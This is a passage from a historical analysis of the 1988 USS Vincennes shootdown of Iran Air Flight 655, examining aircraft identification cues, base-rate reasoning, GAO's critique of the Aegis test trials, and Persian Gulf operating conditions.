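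The crew of *Vincennes* had practised with this cue shortly before reaching the Gulf. In an exercise in the Philippines on 9 May, they relied mainly on the encrypted reply to pick out 17 attacking aircraft from other military flights and the normal traffic around an air base. This worked because the friendly aircraft could send the reply. Over the Gulf, it could not help the crew tell an Iranian fighter from an Iranian airliner, because neither could send it.

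Radar signals from an aircraft can be more useful, because a warship's receivers may recognise a fighter's radar or an airliner's weather radar. Detecting either would have been strong evidence, but none of the three American warships near Flight 655 detected one. Fogarty's experts thought that the airliner's radar would have been difficult to pick up because its narrow beam pointed upwards as the aircraft climbed. An F-14 could also approach with its radar off, and it might carry the Maverick, a television-guided missile that does not need the launching aircraft's radar. Rogers first treated the lack of signals as a reason to wait, so he held fire at 20 miles. He later said that an F-14 could keep its radar off, whereas Carlson took the lack of signals as a sign that the aircraft was harmless.

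Speed did little to help crews tell an airliner from a fighter. According to the Department of Defense report, an Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots and cruises at 450 to 460. Iranian F-14s flew at 350 to 400 knots on patrol and reached 500 to 550 when intercepting other aircraft. The airliner's actual speed of about 380 knots was normal for either aircraft. A reading above 500 knots would have been more suspicious.

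Whether a course towards the ship suggested an attack depended on where the ship was. During the gun battle *Vincennes* had moved to within about a mile of the centreline of the airliner's route, so any airliner flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai would have approached her on a nearly constant bearing. Rogers also thought it odd that the aircraft was three or four miles off the centreline, because he had seen airliners stay on it. Flight 655 was still well inside its corridor, but that was weak evidence that it was civilian, because Iraqi aircraft had followed civilian routes on their way to attack ships.

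Altitude can separate neutral from hostile aircraft better than the other cues, but only when the airliner is high. Fogarty thought crews would probably not regard an aircraft above 25,000 feet as a threat, and he called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent. But an airliner is low just after take-off, and because its trip was short, Flight 655 was to climb no higher than 14,000 feet. Its steady climb was reassuring, though Crowe pointed out that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still come down to attack.

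A flight schedule should help crews identify airliners, since an attacking aircraft will not be listed in it. The command in the Gulf first sent airline schedules to its ships on 28 June, five days before the shootdown. A sailor on *Vincennes* checked the schedule when the contact appeared, but found no entry for that time because the flight was 27 minutes late. A match is evidence that an aircraft is civilian, but when flights are often late, the lack of a match is only weak evidence that it is not.

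The crew's last resort was to call the aircraft by radio. If no one answered, the aircraft could be an enemy ignoring the call or an airliner that had not heard it. Crews arriving in the Gulf learned in their briefing that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military distress frequency. Fogarty thought that the pilot of Flight 655, who did not answer, was probably too busy with the climb to be listening to the civilian distress frequency. Even a pilot who was listening might not have realised that a warning to an "unidentified aircraft" was meant for him. That morning the ship's crew also challenged an Iranian military patrol aircraft, whose crew replied that they were on a search mission and would stay away.

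An attacker could also exploit any sign that crews found reassuring. The force's standing orders from 1986 described terrorist or suicide attack as the most serious threat, and warned that it would probably come from a craft that seemed to be behaving normally. The warning was reasonable, but it made identification harder. If crews could not relax when an aircraft behaved normally and had reason to fire when it didn't, an airliner had few ways to show that it was harmless.

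### The same evidence in three settings

The meaning of a cue depends on how common attackers are among the aircraft that a crew sees. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that 90% of attackers show some suspicious pattern, such as flying towards the ship without answering the radio, and 10% of harmless aircraft show it too. The evidence is nine times likelier from an attacker. To find the odds that an aircraft showing the pattern is hostile, multiply the odds before seeing it by nine:

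odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × 9

The table applies this to 1,000 unknown aircraft in each of three settings.

| Odds of attacker to harmless aircraft | Attackers | Harmless aircraft | Attackers showing the pattern | Harmless aircraft showing the pattern | Chance that an aircraft showing the pattern is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 800 | 200 | 720 | 20 | 97% |
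| 1 to 9 | 100 | 900 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1 to 99 | 10 | 990 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

A battle in the open ocean might resemble the first row, and a quiet day near busy air routes might resemble the last. If a navy trained its crews to fire at any aircraft that shows the pattern, the same crew using the same radar would shoot down 36 attackers for every harmless aircraft in the first setting, but 11 harmless aircraft for every attacker in the last.

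In the last setting, evidence would have to be 99 times more likely from an attacker than from a non-hostile aircraft to give even a 50% chance of hostility. It would have to be about 3,600 times more likely to match the 97% chance in the first setting. None of the cues available to *Vincennes* came close to either ratio when the alternative was an airliner.

Combining several cues can help, but only if they are independent. A second independent cue of the same strength would raise the chance in the last setting from 8% to 45%. On 3 July, however, several of the suspicious facts had a common cause. An airliner that had just left Bandar Abbas for Dubai would be coming from an airfield shared with the military, flying low and heading for a ship near its route. Treating these three facts as separate signs of attack would therefore have overstated the evidence.

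A captain also has to consider how much harm each mistake would do. He should fire if the odds that the aircraft is hostile exceed the harm from destroying a harmless aircraft divided by the harm from failing to stop an attacker. If the two mistakes are equally bad, he should fire when the aircraft is more likely to be hostile than not. He would then fire in the first setting and hold fire in the last, and in the middle setting neither choice would be better.

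Firing in the last setting would make sense only if letting an attacker through were at least 11 times as bad as shooting down a harmless aircraft. That ratio is hard to justify by the number of lives alone, because Flight 655 carried 290 people, a cruiser's crew is of similar size, and one attacking aircraft would be unlikely to kill everyone on board. In the first setting, the calculation favours firing by a wider margin, since holding fire would make sense only if shooting down a harmless aircraft were more than 36 times as bad as missing an attacker.

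The real odds on 3 July are harder to establish because they depend on which aircraft are counted. Iranian military aircraft made up 83% of the contacts that American ships had challenged in the previous month. But these aircraft were not necessarily attacking, and the Iranian air force's last confirmed attack on shipping had been on 2 February. Fogarty records one F-14 patrol a day from Bandar Abbas between 25 June and 2 July, and ten civilian flights scheduled to leave there on 3 July. Some of the ten share a flight number and may have been a single aircraft making several stops.

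These figures suggest that an aircraft leaving the airport was much more likely to be harmless than hostile. Still, a captain would have been right to think an attack more likely that morning than on an ordinary day, though nobody can say how much more likely. A gun battle was under way, and Iranian fighters had taken off during the fighting of 18 April. On three of the previous four days, the F-14 patrol had started only 13 minutes after the time of day when Flight 655 actually took off.

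### The dispute over firing beyond visual range

A crew that fires a missile at an aircraft ten miles away usually cannot see it. Soon after the shootdown, the Los Angeles Times reported a dispute over whether the armed forces should rely at all on weapons fired at targets out of sight. Denny Smith, a Republican congressman who had flown for the Air Force during the Vietnam War, said that the only certain way to identify a target was to send a fighter pilot to look. John Boyd, a retired Air Force weapons designer, asked whether the forces could be sure they were shooting at the people they meant to. Tom Amlie, an Air Force analyst, called the loss of the airliner more proof that fighting beyond visual range "doesn't work".

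The critics had a strong precedent in Vietnam. According to a U.S. Department of Defense account of the air war, American fighters arrived with the Sparrow, a radar-guided missile that crews could fire at targets they could not see. Crews soon found that such shots often endangered other Americans more than the enemy, and went back to identifying aircraft by eye. The Pentagon strictly required visual identification after American fire brought down at least one American jet.

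Amlie also complained that long-range missiles often missed, and he counted only one combat success for the Standard Missile against aircraft before 3 July. Inaccuracy does not explain the loss of Flight 655, since both missiles reached their target. A better IFF system would have made no difference either. The existing one dated from the mid-1950s, and an Air Force official admitted that it did not always work when needed. A new one might have saved American pilots from being shot down by their own side, but it still would not have identified an Iranian airliner as friendly.

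The Navy's main argument was that a captain who waited to see an aircraft might be hit first, because aircraft can launch missiles such as the French Exocet from too far away to be seen. In a major war, both the Air Force and the Navy planned to destroy enemy aircraft before they came within range of American targets. Admiral Thomas Moorer, a former Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, dismissed calls for simpler weapons as "no way to send the youth of our land into war". But when asked whether American forces would shoot down their own aircraft in a European war, he replied, "You can make a flat statement that that is going to happen."

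Moorer's position is easiest to defend in the war he was describing, where attackers are numerous and waiting could lead to the loss of many ships. Smith's is most persuasive where most aircraft are harmless, but his remedy requires a fighter within reach, and on 3 July *Vincennes* had none overhead. The carrier USS *Forrestal*, outside the Gulf, launched an F-14 in the same minute that Flight 655 took off. The engagement lasted about seven minutes, and no American pilot got close enough to see the aircraft.

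The argument from the Exocet also applies only partly to the threat Rogers thought he faced. The Department of Defense report gives the Maverick a maximum range of 13 nautical miles, but the aircraft's crew had to keep the ship in sight to use it, and observers on *Vincennes* had estimated visibility that morning at eight to ten miles. An F-14 with Mavericks might therefore have had to come closer than 13 miles, and one with bombs would have had to come within two. But Rogers believed his own missiles became less effective inside ten miles, so waiting until a lookout could recognise the aircraft would have used up most of the distance in which he could expect to stop it.

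## What the operational tests of 1983 to 1986 measured

Before 1988, the Navy could have learned how a crew handles an ambiguous aircraft by including one in a trial. By then it had been testing Aegis for more than a decade, first on an old test ship, then at a land site and, from 1983, aboard *Ticonderoga*. The Operational Test and Evaluation Force (OPTEVFOR), a Navy command, ran the operational trials and reported the results. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office Congress created in the Pentagon in 1983, was supposed to oversee such trials in all the services and tell Congress whether they were adequate. DOT&E had no permanent director until April 1985, after the best-known Aegis trials were over.

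The most detailed public account of these trials is GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988), an audit of the operational testing of six weapons. Four members of Congress requested it in June 1987. The auditors finished their fieldwork in March 1988, before the loss of Flight 655 on 3 July, and published on 26 July. The public version omits classified passages, including most of what the auditors wrote about the targets and about how hard the trials pushed the equipment, so readers have GAO's conclusions on those points but not the evidence for them.

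### *Norton Sound* and Moorestown

Aegis first went to sea because members of Congress wanted the Navy to test and maintain it there. In the summer of 1974 Rear Admiral Meyer had the prototype radar and computers moved from RCA's plant in New Jersey to the test ship USS *Norton Sound*. The conversion took just over three months. According to Hayes and Smith, by December the ship could track targets and control missiles better than any other air defence ship in the Navy, and in January 1975 it fired successfully at a variety of targets. The Secretary of the Navy then released some of the money he had been withholding until the trials were over. Hayes and Smith don't say how many targets there were or how many were hit, so their account shows that the prototype worked at sea but not how well.

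In 1976 Meyer's office began building a permanent site on RCA's land at Moorestown, New Jersey. Engineers tested software and sailors trained there, and Meyer used it to show admirals and members of Congress what Aegis could do. Operational testing at Moorestown began in 1979, but nobody could fire a missile there, so computers simulated the engagements.

GAO did not consider this enough preparation for a warship. In February 1983, a month after the Navy commissioned *Ticonderoga*, GAO reported that the Navy had not adequately tested the ship's combat system and planned to hold the operational tests between May and September. The Department of Defense acknowledged that testing against certain enemy threats would be incomplete when the ship entered service.

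### *Ticonderoga* at sea

Hayes and Smith date the first sea trials to April 1983. That summer Denny Smith, the congressman who later argued for identifying aircraft by eye, alleged that Aegis had failed the trials. Senator Gary Hart, then running for president, asked whether the Pentagon's testing system was "fundamentally dishonest". Admiral James Watkins, the Navy's top officer, acknowledged that software had failed in April and promised more tests in September. After those tests, he and the Navy Secretary, John Lehman, both wrote to reassure Denny Smith. Lehman called Aegis "the most carefully tested combat system ever built".

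Smith kept up his campaign and found an ally in Senator Charles Grassley, who questioned Lehman and Watkins in February 1984. Lehman accused Grassley of grandstanding and said that *Ticonderoga* was performing splendidly on its first deployment, off Lebanon. A week later the Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Pentagon's head of research and engineering had told the Secretary of Defense about serious design problems. Lehman then admitted to reporters that "actual missile kills ... have not been that impressive".

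The score behind that remark is uncertain. According to an account in the trade press, *Ticonderoga* hit only six of 18 targets in a trial before April 1984 because its crew was poorly trained. The account does not make clear which trial this was. Lehman's admission is consistent with a low score, but he gave no figure.

Lehman privately ordered "a fully challenging test series", which the Navy held near Puerto Rico from 23 to 29 April 1984. The same trade account puts its cost at $30 million and the score at 10 of 11 drones. In one event four drones attacked at once, two aimed at *Ticonderoga* and the others at two imaginary ships, a battleship 17 miles from the cruiser and an oiler nine miles away. The drone aimed at the oiler got through. Navy officials said the cruiser had not detected it because the drone crossed the beams of several jammers and there was heavy chaff.

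This event had the main features of the raid the designers had planned for, with several attackers at once, jamming, chaff and other ships to protect. But it had only four attackers, whereas Farris and Hunt had considered 60.

If both reported scores are right, *Ticonderoga*'s hit rate rose from 33% to 91%. The samples are small, but if the ship had been equally likely to hit each drone in both trials, an improvement this large would occur only about three times in 1,000. Something probably changed between the trials, but the scores are not enough to tell whether it was the equipment, the crew or the difficulty of the test.

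*Ticonderoga* took part in further tests in September 1984, with a newer version of the Standard Missile, and the Navy tested Aegis at sea again in 1986. GAO's public text gives no scores for these tests, but the auditors found that success against targets in the sea trials was "generally consistent", except in April 1984. The words describing the exception are missing. The April results were presumably better, since the auditors' summary of DOT&E's assessment calls that trial "highly successful". If so, the results of the later trials were closer to those of 1983 than to those of the April 1984 trial, which the Navy had celebrated.

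DOT&E described the September 1984 testing more favourably in a letter to Smith of 19 March 1986, which said that the ship had tracked targets about as well as in April. That could be true even if the ship hit fewer of them, because a ship can track a drone without destroying it. GAO's comment on the claim is classified.

### What the crews knew in advance

The crews in these trials were seldom surprised. Safety rules and the shape of the test ranges meant that drones could come from only one predictable sector. GAO found that notices available to the crew gave the time of an event to within six to eight hours and named the type of aircraft that would launch the drones. A sailor who knew the launching aircraft could work out the type of drone, and so how it would probably fly. Crews also received intelligence notices before the trials, but GAO never obtained a sample and could not judge how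 specific they were.

The preparations for each event with jamming gave further warning. Aircraft dropped chaff and then left the area, so anyone watching the radar could tell where to look and roughly when. In the 1983 trials the testers made the crew keep SPY-1 off during these preparations, but they dropped that restriction in the later trials, so the crew could have watched in April 1984. OPTEVFOR staff told the auditors that it took no "mental magician" to know which direction the drones would come from.

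OPTEVFOR's report on the April 1984 tests said that *Ticonderoga*'s commander was told the direction and arrangement of the attacks just beforehand. It did not discuss what the rest of the crew could have deduced.

A captain in the Gulf might also have received intelligence about an attack, but the notices in the trials were reliable, and GAO found no trial in which intelligence was missing or wrong. A crew could therefore do well in the trials without questioning what it had been told, whereas the crew of *Vincennes* mainly needed to question what it had been told once somebody had reported an F-14.

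### Repairs and weather

Halfway through the trial of September 1983, the testers found that *Ticonderoga*'s radar was not working properly. They paused the trial while the ship went into port for repairs with outside help. Before April 1984, a special Navy engineering unit found and repaired other flaws, including a faulty component that had caused failures in earlier operational tests. Test officials told GAO that such repairs in port were typical. GAO replied that in combat a ship may not be able to leave whenever it needs help.

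According to the Los Angeles Times' *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster*, the SPY-1 radar on *Vincennes* suffered what the Pentagon called "minor degradation" about a month before the shootdown. The problem lasted at least 16 days, until a special part was flown to the ship in the Gulf of Oman. This supports GAO's point about repairs but does not help explain the shootdown on 3 July, because the radar tracked Flight 655 accurately that day.

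GAO found that a weather effect called ducting also helped *Ticonderoga* track two low-flying targets in April 1984. In ducting, layers of air over the sea bend radar waves so that they follow the surface, and a ship can detect low objects that would normally be below its horizon. OPTEVFOR's report gave the range and altitude at which the ship detected a target but did not mention the conditions, and DOT&E's letter to Smith did not make them explicit either. Anyone relying on those documents would have attributed the detection range to the radar alone.

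The better score in April 1984 therefore has several possible explanations. The crew may have been better trained, engineers had repaired the ship beforehand, the radar could stay on during the preparations, and atmospheric ducting was favourable for at least two targets. The improvement could still have been real. The benefits of better training and a repaired component would have lasted, but in a war a crew could not count on ducting or a view of the preparations.

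### Scores without a pass mark

The test plans for the destroyer that was to carry the next version of Aegis set no numerical standard for success against aircraft and missiles, and called only for a "qualitative assessment". OPTEVFOR told GAO that it saw no point in setting a number because it could never have enough missiles and drones to get statistically valid results in every situation Aegis might meet. GAO replied that the shortage might explain why the results were not statistically valid, but not why nobody had specified the level of performance the Navy wanted.

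Farris and Hunt's calculation required a defence that stops more than 99 of every 100 attackers. To show this by live firing with the usual 95% confidence, the Navy would have had to hit about 300 drones in a row, which it could not have afforded. But a required hit rate is useful even when a trial is too small to settle whether the ship meets it. If the Navy had said beforehand that it wanted nine hits in ten, six hits out of 18 would have been a clear failure, and officials could not have argued afterwards about whether it was good enough.

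The trials at sea covered a range of tactical situations and several kinds of target, with and without jamming, but OPTEVFOR ran too few trials of any one situation to learn much about it. In the four-drone event off Puerto Rico, for example, the ship stopped three drones and missed one. This result is weak evidence of how good the ship was, because a ship that stops only half of all attackers would stop at least three out of four in about 31% of such events, while one that stops 95% would let at least one through about 19% of the time. OPTEVFOR's policy was to report each set of results without mentioning this weakness.

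Simulation might have filled the gap, because it costs far less than firing missiles. The Pentagon relied on it for the new destroyer, which would not go to sea until about 1990. Officials argued that success at Moorestown predicted success for the destroyer, because earlier results there had matched the cruiser's results at sea. DOT&E reported an "excellent correlation" between the two sets of results.

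GAO checked this claim by calculating the overall success rate at sea, which OPTEVFOR had not reported, and comparing it with the rate in the simulations. The figures are classified, but the auditors concluded that the Moorestown simulations had not predicted the results at sea for engaging targets, the most important part of the test. The claim may have held for detection and tracking, where the auditors did not dispute it. The equipment at Moorestown was also less complete than the argument implied. When OPTEVFOR tested the destroyer's radar there in June 1986, the radar had one antenna face instead of four and its connections to the control computers were unfinished, and the test covered only detection and tracking.

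A Navy admiral had raised the same objection in 1983, when he headed the Pentagon office that preceded DOT&E. He rejected a draft test plan for the destroyer because testing at Moorestown was not realistic enough. He wanted live missiles fired at realistic targets before the Navy committed to full production. He left office soon afterwards, and the auditors found no such firings in any later plan.

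### The testers' replies

DOT&E told Congress on 30 September 1986 that testing of the Aegis cruisers had been extensive and, overall, adequate for judging the destroyer. It wrote to Smith that the trials had been as realistic as safety and equipment allowed. GAO concluded that the evidence did not support either the judgement of adequacy or the picture of a highly effective system. GAO did not seek formal comments from the Pentagon, although DOT&E commented informally on a draft, so most of what is known about the testers' position comes from their critics.

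Even if DOT&E's statement about realism is correct, the trials may still have been weak, because poor test equipment could have limited how realistic they were. In DOT&E's *FY 1987 Annual Report* (1988), sent to Congress four months before the shootdown, the office's first permanent director called the Pentagon's test resources "woefully inadequate". He was writing about all the services and arguing for more money.

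OPTEVFOR said that the attacks came from a predictable direction because ranges have safety limits and its staff could not measure results properly in the open sea. GAO replied that a system for controlling drones far from land already existed, and that testers would need fewer instruments if the ship fired missiles with live warheads, because a destroyed drone is easy to count as a hit. This answers the objection about measurement, but GAO did not say what such trials would cost or whether the Navy had enough drones for them.

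OPTEVFOR's staff also argued that what the crew knew did not matter, because Aegis could run fully automatically. Any reply from GAO is missing from the public text.

This argument has some merit. A computer instructed to fire at anything that meets certain conditions reacts as fast to an unexpected attack as to an expected one. If the crew had loaded those instructions and then left the system alone, surprise would have added little delay. A trial with warnings could then have given a fair estimate of how well the equipment would perform without them.

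But that holds only if the crews in the trials ran Aegis in this way, which the public text does not confirm. Even when the system runs by itself, people first choose its settings. A crew that expects a certain type of drone from a certain direction can load rules to suit it and have the equipment ready at the right hour. The explanation reported for the score of six out of 18 also weakens OPTEVFOR's position. If poor training could make a crew miss two-thirds of the targets, then the crew's actions affected the result, and so could what it knew in advance.

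The argument would also limit what the trials could show about 3 July. On *Vincennes* the crew judged the aircraft and operated the launch by hand. If the crews in the trials did the same, their warnings mattered and probably raised the scores. The scores don't measure how well people decide whether to fire if the crews let the system run automatically. Automatic operation suits a test range where everything approaching the ship is a drone, but a sensible captain would not have used it for long-range missiles beneath the Gulf's air routes.

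### Raids and neutral aircraft

The public text on Aegis in GAO's audit mentions neither the Persian Gulf nor airliners. But Time's report on the audit described Aegis as the system on American ships in the Gulf, so readers could easily have taken GAO's criticisms as an explanation of the shootdown. The auditors complained that the trials were too easy as tests of defence against an attack. For Flight 655, the important question is whether the trials tested a crew's ability to hold fire.

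More drones, heavier jamming and surprise attacks would have made the trials a better measure of raid defence, but might only have taught crews to fire sooner. Even a small and predictable trial would have shown whether a crew could hold fire if it had included one drone flying an airliner's profile, as Fogarty later suggested for missile exercises.

Such a test need not have been expensive. If the crew makes the right decision, it fires no missile and the drone can fly again. The Navy would not have needed hundreds of runs to find a serious problem either. If crews wrongly fired on one harmless aircraft in ten, there would be about a 96% chance of seeing at least one mistake in 30 passes. The Navy could have disconnected the ship's missiles and used ordinary aircraft, or used simulated aircraft at Moorestown. The main difficulty would have been that sailors who know a trial includes harmless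 aircraft may be more careful than in combat.

GAO found no significant problem with the physical environment of the Aegis trials, and Aegis was the only one of the six weapons to pass on this point. The trials may still have left out civilian air traffic, because the auditors compared them with the "intended range" of environments in the Pentagon's own test plans and requirements. If those documents described a war at sea and did not mention civilian air traffic, a trial without any would have passed. The auditors' checklist for the physical environment included clutter and IFF, but it gives no detail about IFF, which in any case mainly identifies friends.

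The public text gives one requirement relevant to the Gulf. The plans for the destroyer said it should be able to fight aircraft, submarines and surface ships at the same time, with or without help from friendly aircraft. *Vincennes* was nearly in that situation on 3 July, fighting gunboats with no fighter overhead while an unknown aircraft approached. But the requirement concerned action against threats, and the destroyer could not fire missiles at aerial targets until it went to sea.

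None of these accounts describes a neutral aircraft in a trial. Hayes and Smith mention only targets, the trade report mentions only drones, and GAO mentions only drones and the aircraft that supported them. McCloskey's account of a fleet exercise has friends and enemies but no neutrals. Chelimsky, the official in charge of the audit, presented it to a House panel ten weeks after the shootdown. The unrealistic conditions she listed in *Weapons Testing* (1988) still concerned the enemy and the crews: weak jamming, easy targets, hostile forces that were too few or too primitive, and crews with too much warning. Neutral aircraft could still appear in the classified passages or in OPTEVFOR's own reports, so these accounts do not prove that the Navy never included one.

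The Navy gained some experience of Aegis among civilian aircraft from deployments rather than from the tests. An officer wrote to the Naval Institute's magazine that a light plane had approached *Ticonderoga* near Beirut harbour and that the ship never detected it. He thought people had exaggerated how well its radar could follow contacts against the coast. This is one man's account, and Hayes and Smith leave the matter open. If he was right, Lehman's praise for the ship's performance off Lebanon was too generous, but the ship had failed to detect an aircraft rather than misidentified one.

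According to Defense Media Network, an Aegis cruiser directed the F-14s that intercepted an airliner carrying terrorists over the Mediterranean one night in 1985. The cruiser's clear picture of the surrounding traffic helped, which is good evidence that Aegis could be useful among civilian aircraft. But the Americans were looking for a particular airliner and had fighters in the air to intercept it, and *Vincennes* had neither advantage.

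## Conditions in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988

The Navy tested Aegis on ranges where almost everything that flew towards the ship was a target, but in the Persian Gulf most aircraft were harmless and the crew had to watch them all. A week after the shootdown, the Los Angeles Times' *No Room for Error in Navy’s Mission* quoted Admiral Crowe calling the mission there "an accident waiting to happen". He also complained that the Navy was "fighting in a lake".

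### Distances and air routes

The Gulf is about 180 nautical miles across at its widest. The Strait of Hormuz, its only outlet to the ocean, narrows to a little over 20. Phillips's scheme for defending a carrier group needed much more room, with fighters working up to 300 nautical miles out. A cruiser anywhere in the Gulf is within 100 nautical miles of at least one coast, and near the Strait it is that close to both.

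Short distances in the Gulf gave ships little warning of approaching aircraft. An aircraft flying at 500 knots takes about 23 minutes to close from 200 nautical miles to ten, the range inside which Captain Rogers thought his missiles became less effective. If the ship first detects the aircraft 47 miles away, as *Vincennes* detected Flight 655 over the runway at Bandar Abbas, the aircraft reaches that range in about four and a half minutes. A better radar would not have given *Vincennes* more warning, because Flight 655 had only just left the ground.

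According to the Department of Defense report, 18 commercial air routes crossed the Gulf and covered at least half of its navigable waters. Twelve of them crossed the southern Gulf and the Strait. A warship on patrol there could hardly avoid passing under them, and its crew could learn little about an aircraft from its presence on one. If the routes covered half the area, every airliner kept to them and attackers ignored them, an attacker would still be on a route about half the time, so an airliner would be only twice as likely as an attacker to be there.

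Flight 655 used a route called Amber 59, which runs 123 nautical miles from Bandar Abbas to Sharjah, next to Dubai. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations civil aviation agency, counted the traffic on the route for a report it completed in November 1988. Iran cited the figures in its *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (1990), part of its suit against the United States at the International Court of Justice. Between 2 June and 3 July, 66 airliners used the route, about two a day and never more than six in a day. Thirty of them were flying between Kabul and Dubai or Jeddah. The other 36 were Iran Air flights between Bandar Abbas and Dubai or Sharjah, little more than one a day.

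These numbers are small compared with the roughly 250 flights a day that passed through Oman's control centre. Most of that traffic was also easy to recognise. Fogarty's team noted that crews could identify an airliner fairly easily if it flew high and never approached Iran. Airliners climbing out of an Iranian airport were hard to identify, but there were few of them.

### Bandar Abbas and the Iranian air force

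Bandar Abbas was the only active Iranian airport in the southern Gulf that airliners and military aircraft shared. On 3 July the Iranian air force had about six working F-4 fighters there, at least one F-14 and a C-130 transport. Its fighters flew 25 two-aircraft patrols from the airport between 2 and 15 June, or nearly two a day. Most of the airport's other civil flights went inland, so a ship's crew watching aircraft head out to sea from Bandar Abbas may have seen fighters at least as often as airliners, unless many of the patrols stayed over land.

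This partly supports the crew's suspicion of anything leaving that airport. But the patrols were not attacks, and American officers did not know what they were for. Iran had only just begun to send up fighters in pairs instead of singly. On 18 June the American command in the Gulf warned its ships to expect "more aggressive behavior", after reports that Iran planned to refit some F-4s with bombs and missiles for attacking surface targets. On about 25 June Iran moved one to three F-14s to Bandar Abbas from Bushehr, farther up the Gulf. American ships challenged no F-14s in the first half of June and seven between then and 2 July.

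The command's message about the F-14s described them as an increased threat to allied aircraft and did not mention ships. The United States had sold Iran the F-14 without any means of attacking ships. According to Cox, American intelligence had no evidence that Iran had added any, but analysts thought it possible because Iranian engineers had adapted other aircraft in this way. Intelligence officers had also reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a force separate from the regular military, were training pilots for suicide missions, and they had warned of an unusual attack over the 4 July weekend. A captain could not tell from these warnings whether a particular F-14 was patrolling, scouting for someone else or attacking.

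Iran's air force and warships had made 187 attacks on shipping since March 1984, most of them with fighters. Most of the attacks came before August 1986. After that, Iran rarely used fighters, apparently to save aircraft.

By 1987 the main danger to merchant ships came from small boats with rockets and machine guns. Iran attacked 88 ships that year, about half of them at night. Nearly three-quarters of the attacks took place in the shipping lanes between the island of Abu Musa and the United Arab Emirates. Supertankers 1,000 feet long shared these waters with dhows, the region's small wooden trading vessels, so a warship's crew had to tell harmless boats and aircraft from dangerous ones. Iran had also laid six minefields in the Gulf and the Gulf of Oman. One mine damaged the tanker *Bridgeton* in July 1987, and another nearly sank the frigate USS *Samuel B. Roberts* in April 1988.

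### What pilots and warships could tell each other

The United States tried to protect airliners by asking pilots to identify themselves. On 8 September 1987 it issued a new notice to airmen, the standard bulletin for warning pilots of hazards. It told pilots over the Gulf to listen on a distress frequency, 121.5 megahertz for civil aircraft or 243 for military ones, and to state their identity and intentions when a warship asked. A pilot who did not answer, or who flew in a threatening way, might come under fire. Crowe complained afterwards that few airlines had changed their routes.

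Iran argued that these notices were unlawful because the United States was stationing ships wherever it pleased and expecting neighbouring countries to rearrange their air traffic. It also claimed that American warships challenged virtually every aircraft that came near them. The Navy counted 150 challenges in the month before the shootdown, only two of them to airliners, which does not fit that claim. But these figures come from the Navy itself and do not cover earlier months.

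Even an airliner that answered a warship's challenge could end up in danger. On 8 June the frigate USS *Halyburton* repeatedly challenged British Airways Flight 147 as it was landing at Dubai. The frigate's crew directed the pilot to turn without knowing what air traffic controllers had told the aircraft around him. He acknowledged the call and turned, which led to a near miss with another airliner. Dubai's controllers protested and the American embassy apologised.

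Most of the calls to Flight 655 could not have reached the cockpit. UPI (1988), a news agency, reported from ICAO's summary that American ships made seven calls on the military distress frequency, which the airliner had no equipment to receive, and four on 121.5, three from *Vincennes* and one from *Sides*. The pilots knew that their airline required them to monitor 121.5 over the Gulf. ICAO's conclusions, reprinted as *Excerpts From Report of Icao Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989), describe a properly certificated crew and no sign that anyone was unfit to fly. ICAO thought that the pilots either were not yet listening to 121.5 or did not realise that the calls were for them.

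Meanwhile the pilots were talking to air traffic controllers in English on open channels. At 9:37 controllers in Tehran told their colleagues in the Emirates which transponder code the flight would send. At 9:43, as *Vincennes* opened fire on the gunboats, the tower at Bandar Abbas cleared the flight to travel to Dubai at 14,000 feet. The pilot reported his height several times as he climbed, and signed off with "thank you, good day" 11 seconds before the missiles left the ship. An officer listening to those channels would have known the aircraft's name, destination, height and code.

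According to the Department of Defense report, American ships in the Gulf each had one radio for the civil aviation band, which they kept on 121.5 MHz. Changing its preset frequencies could take more than an hour. ICAO concluded that the ships could not monitor air traffic control.

Iran disputed this, pointing to a passage in the American report that it said acknowledged the ships could listen. It also noted that Fogarty knew which runway the airliner had used and what its pilot had told the controllers. When a Senate committee asked Fogarty how he knew, he said he could answer only in closed session.

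Both accounts may be partly right. A ship could perhaps have tuned to the controllers' channel if it gave up the distress frequency, and the briefing for arriving ships allowed for some of them being on a regional control frequency. American intelligence may also have recorded the airliner's messages without anyone passing them to *Vincennes* within seven minutes. If ICAO meant that listening was technically impossible, it probably overstated the case. But Iran's evidence does not show that the *Vincennes* crew heard anything, and if they had, their belief that they were facing an F-14 would be much harder to explain.

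ICAO's findings are not fully independent either. Iran complained that the agency had taken many of its facts from the American report without being able to check them. Where the two reports agree, ICAO may therefore have copied the point from the American report.

The Navy's remaining methods of warning an aircraft suited military pilots better than civil ones. Under standing orders, a captain who got no answer by radio was to try something else, such as pointing a fire control radar at the aircraft, manoeuvring so that his guns could be aimed at it, firing flares or flashing lights. Fighters have a receiver that warns the pilot when a radar locks on, but airliners normally do not. An airline pilot several miles away might also miss a flare or not understand it. If the aircraft flew on, the captain therefore learned little about whether it was an airliner.

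Ships could also consult the airline timetable that the command had sent out on 28 June. ICAO found that Flight 655 normally left close to its scheduled time. Because the region had several time zones, the scheduled departure was at 9:50 in Bandar Abbas, 10:20 in Dubai and 9:20 in Bahrain, where the American commander had his flagship. Cox cites the change of time zone, the flight's delay and the dim light in the combat information centre as reasons why the sailor who checked the timetable failed to find the flight.

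Better coordination between warships and controllers might have removed the need for most of this guesswork. Eleven days after the shootdown, ICAO's governing council told its officials to "continue their efforts" to arrange such coordination, according to ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992). That wording suggests somebody had seen the need before 3 July but had not yet persuaded the governments concerned.

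### USS *Stark* and the rules of engagement

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi Mirage jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS *Stark*, killing 37 of her crew. Iraq was not an enemy of the United States, and in the American account the attack was a mistake. According to the Los Angeles Times, the crew first detected the jet nine minutes before the launch, and a missile hit two minutes after it. A board of inquiry found it unacceptable that the captain, Glenn Brindel, had not defended the ship, and the Navy forced him out.

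Commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules of engagement. According to Crowe, these "clarified" their authority to act against hostile intent and stressed that they did not have to wait to be shot at. The force's standing orders, last amended in September 1986 as far as the published extracts show, already contained the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." So the revision probably changed the emphasis more than what a captain was allowed to do.

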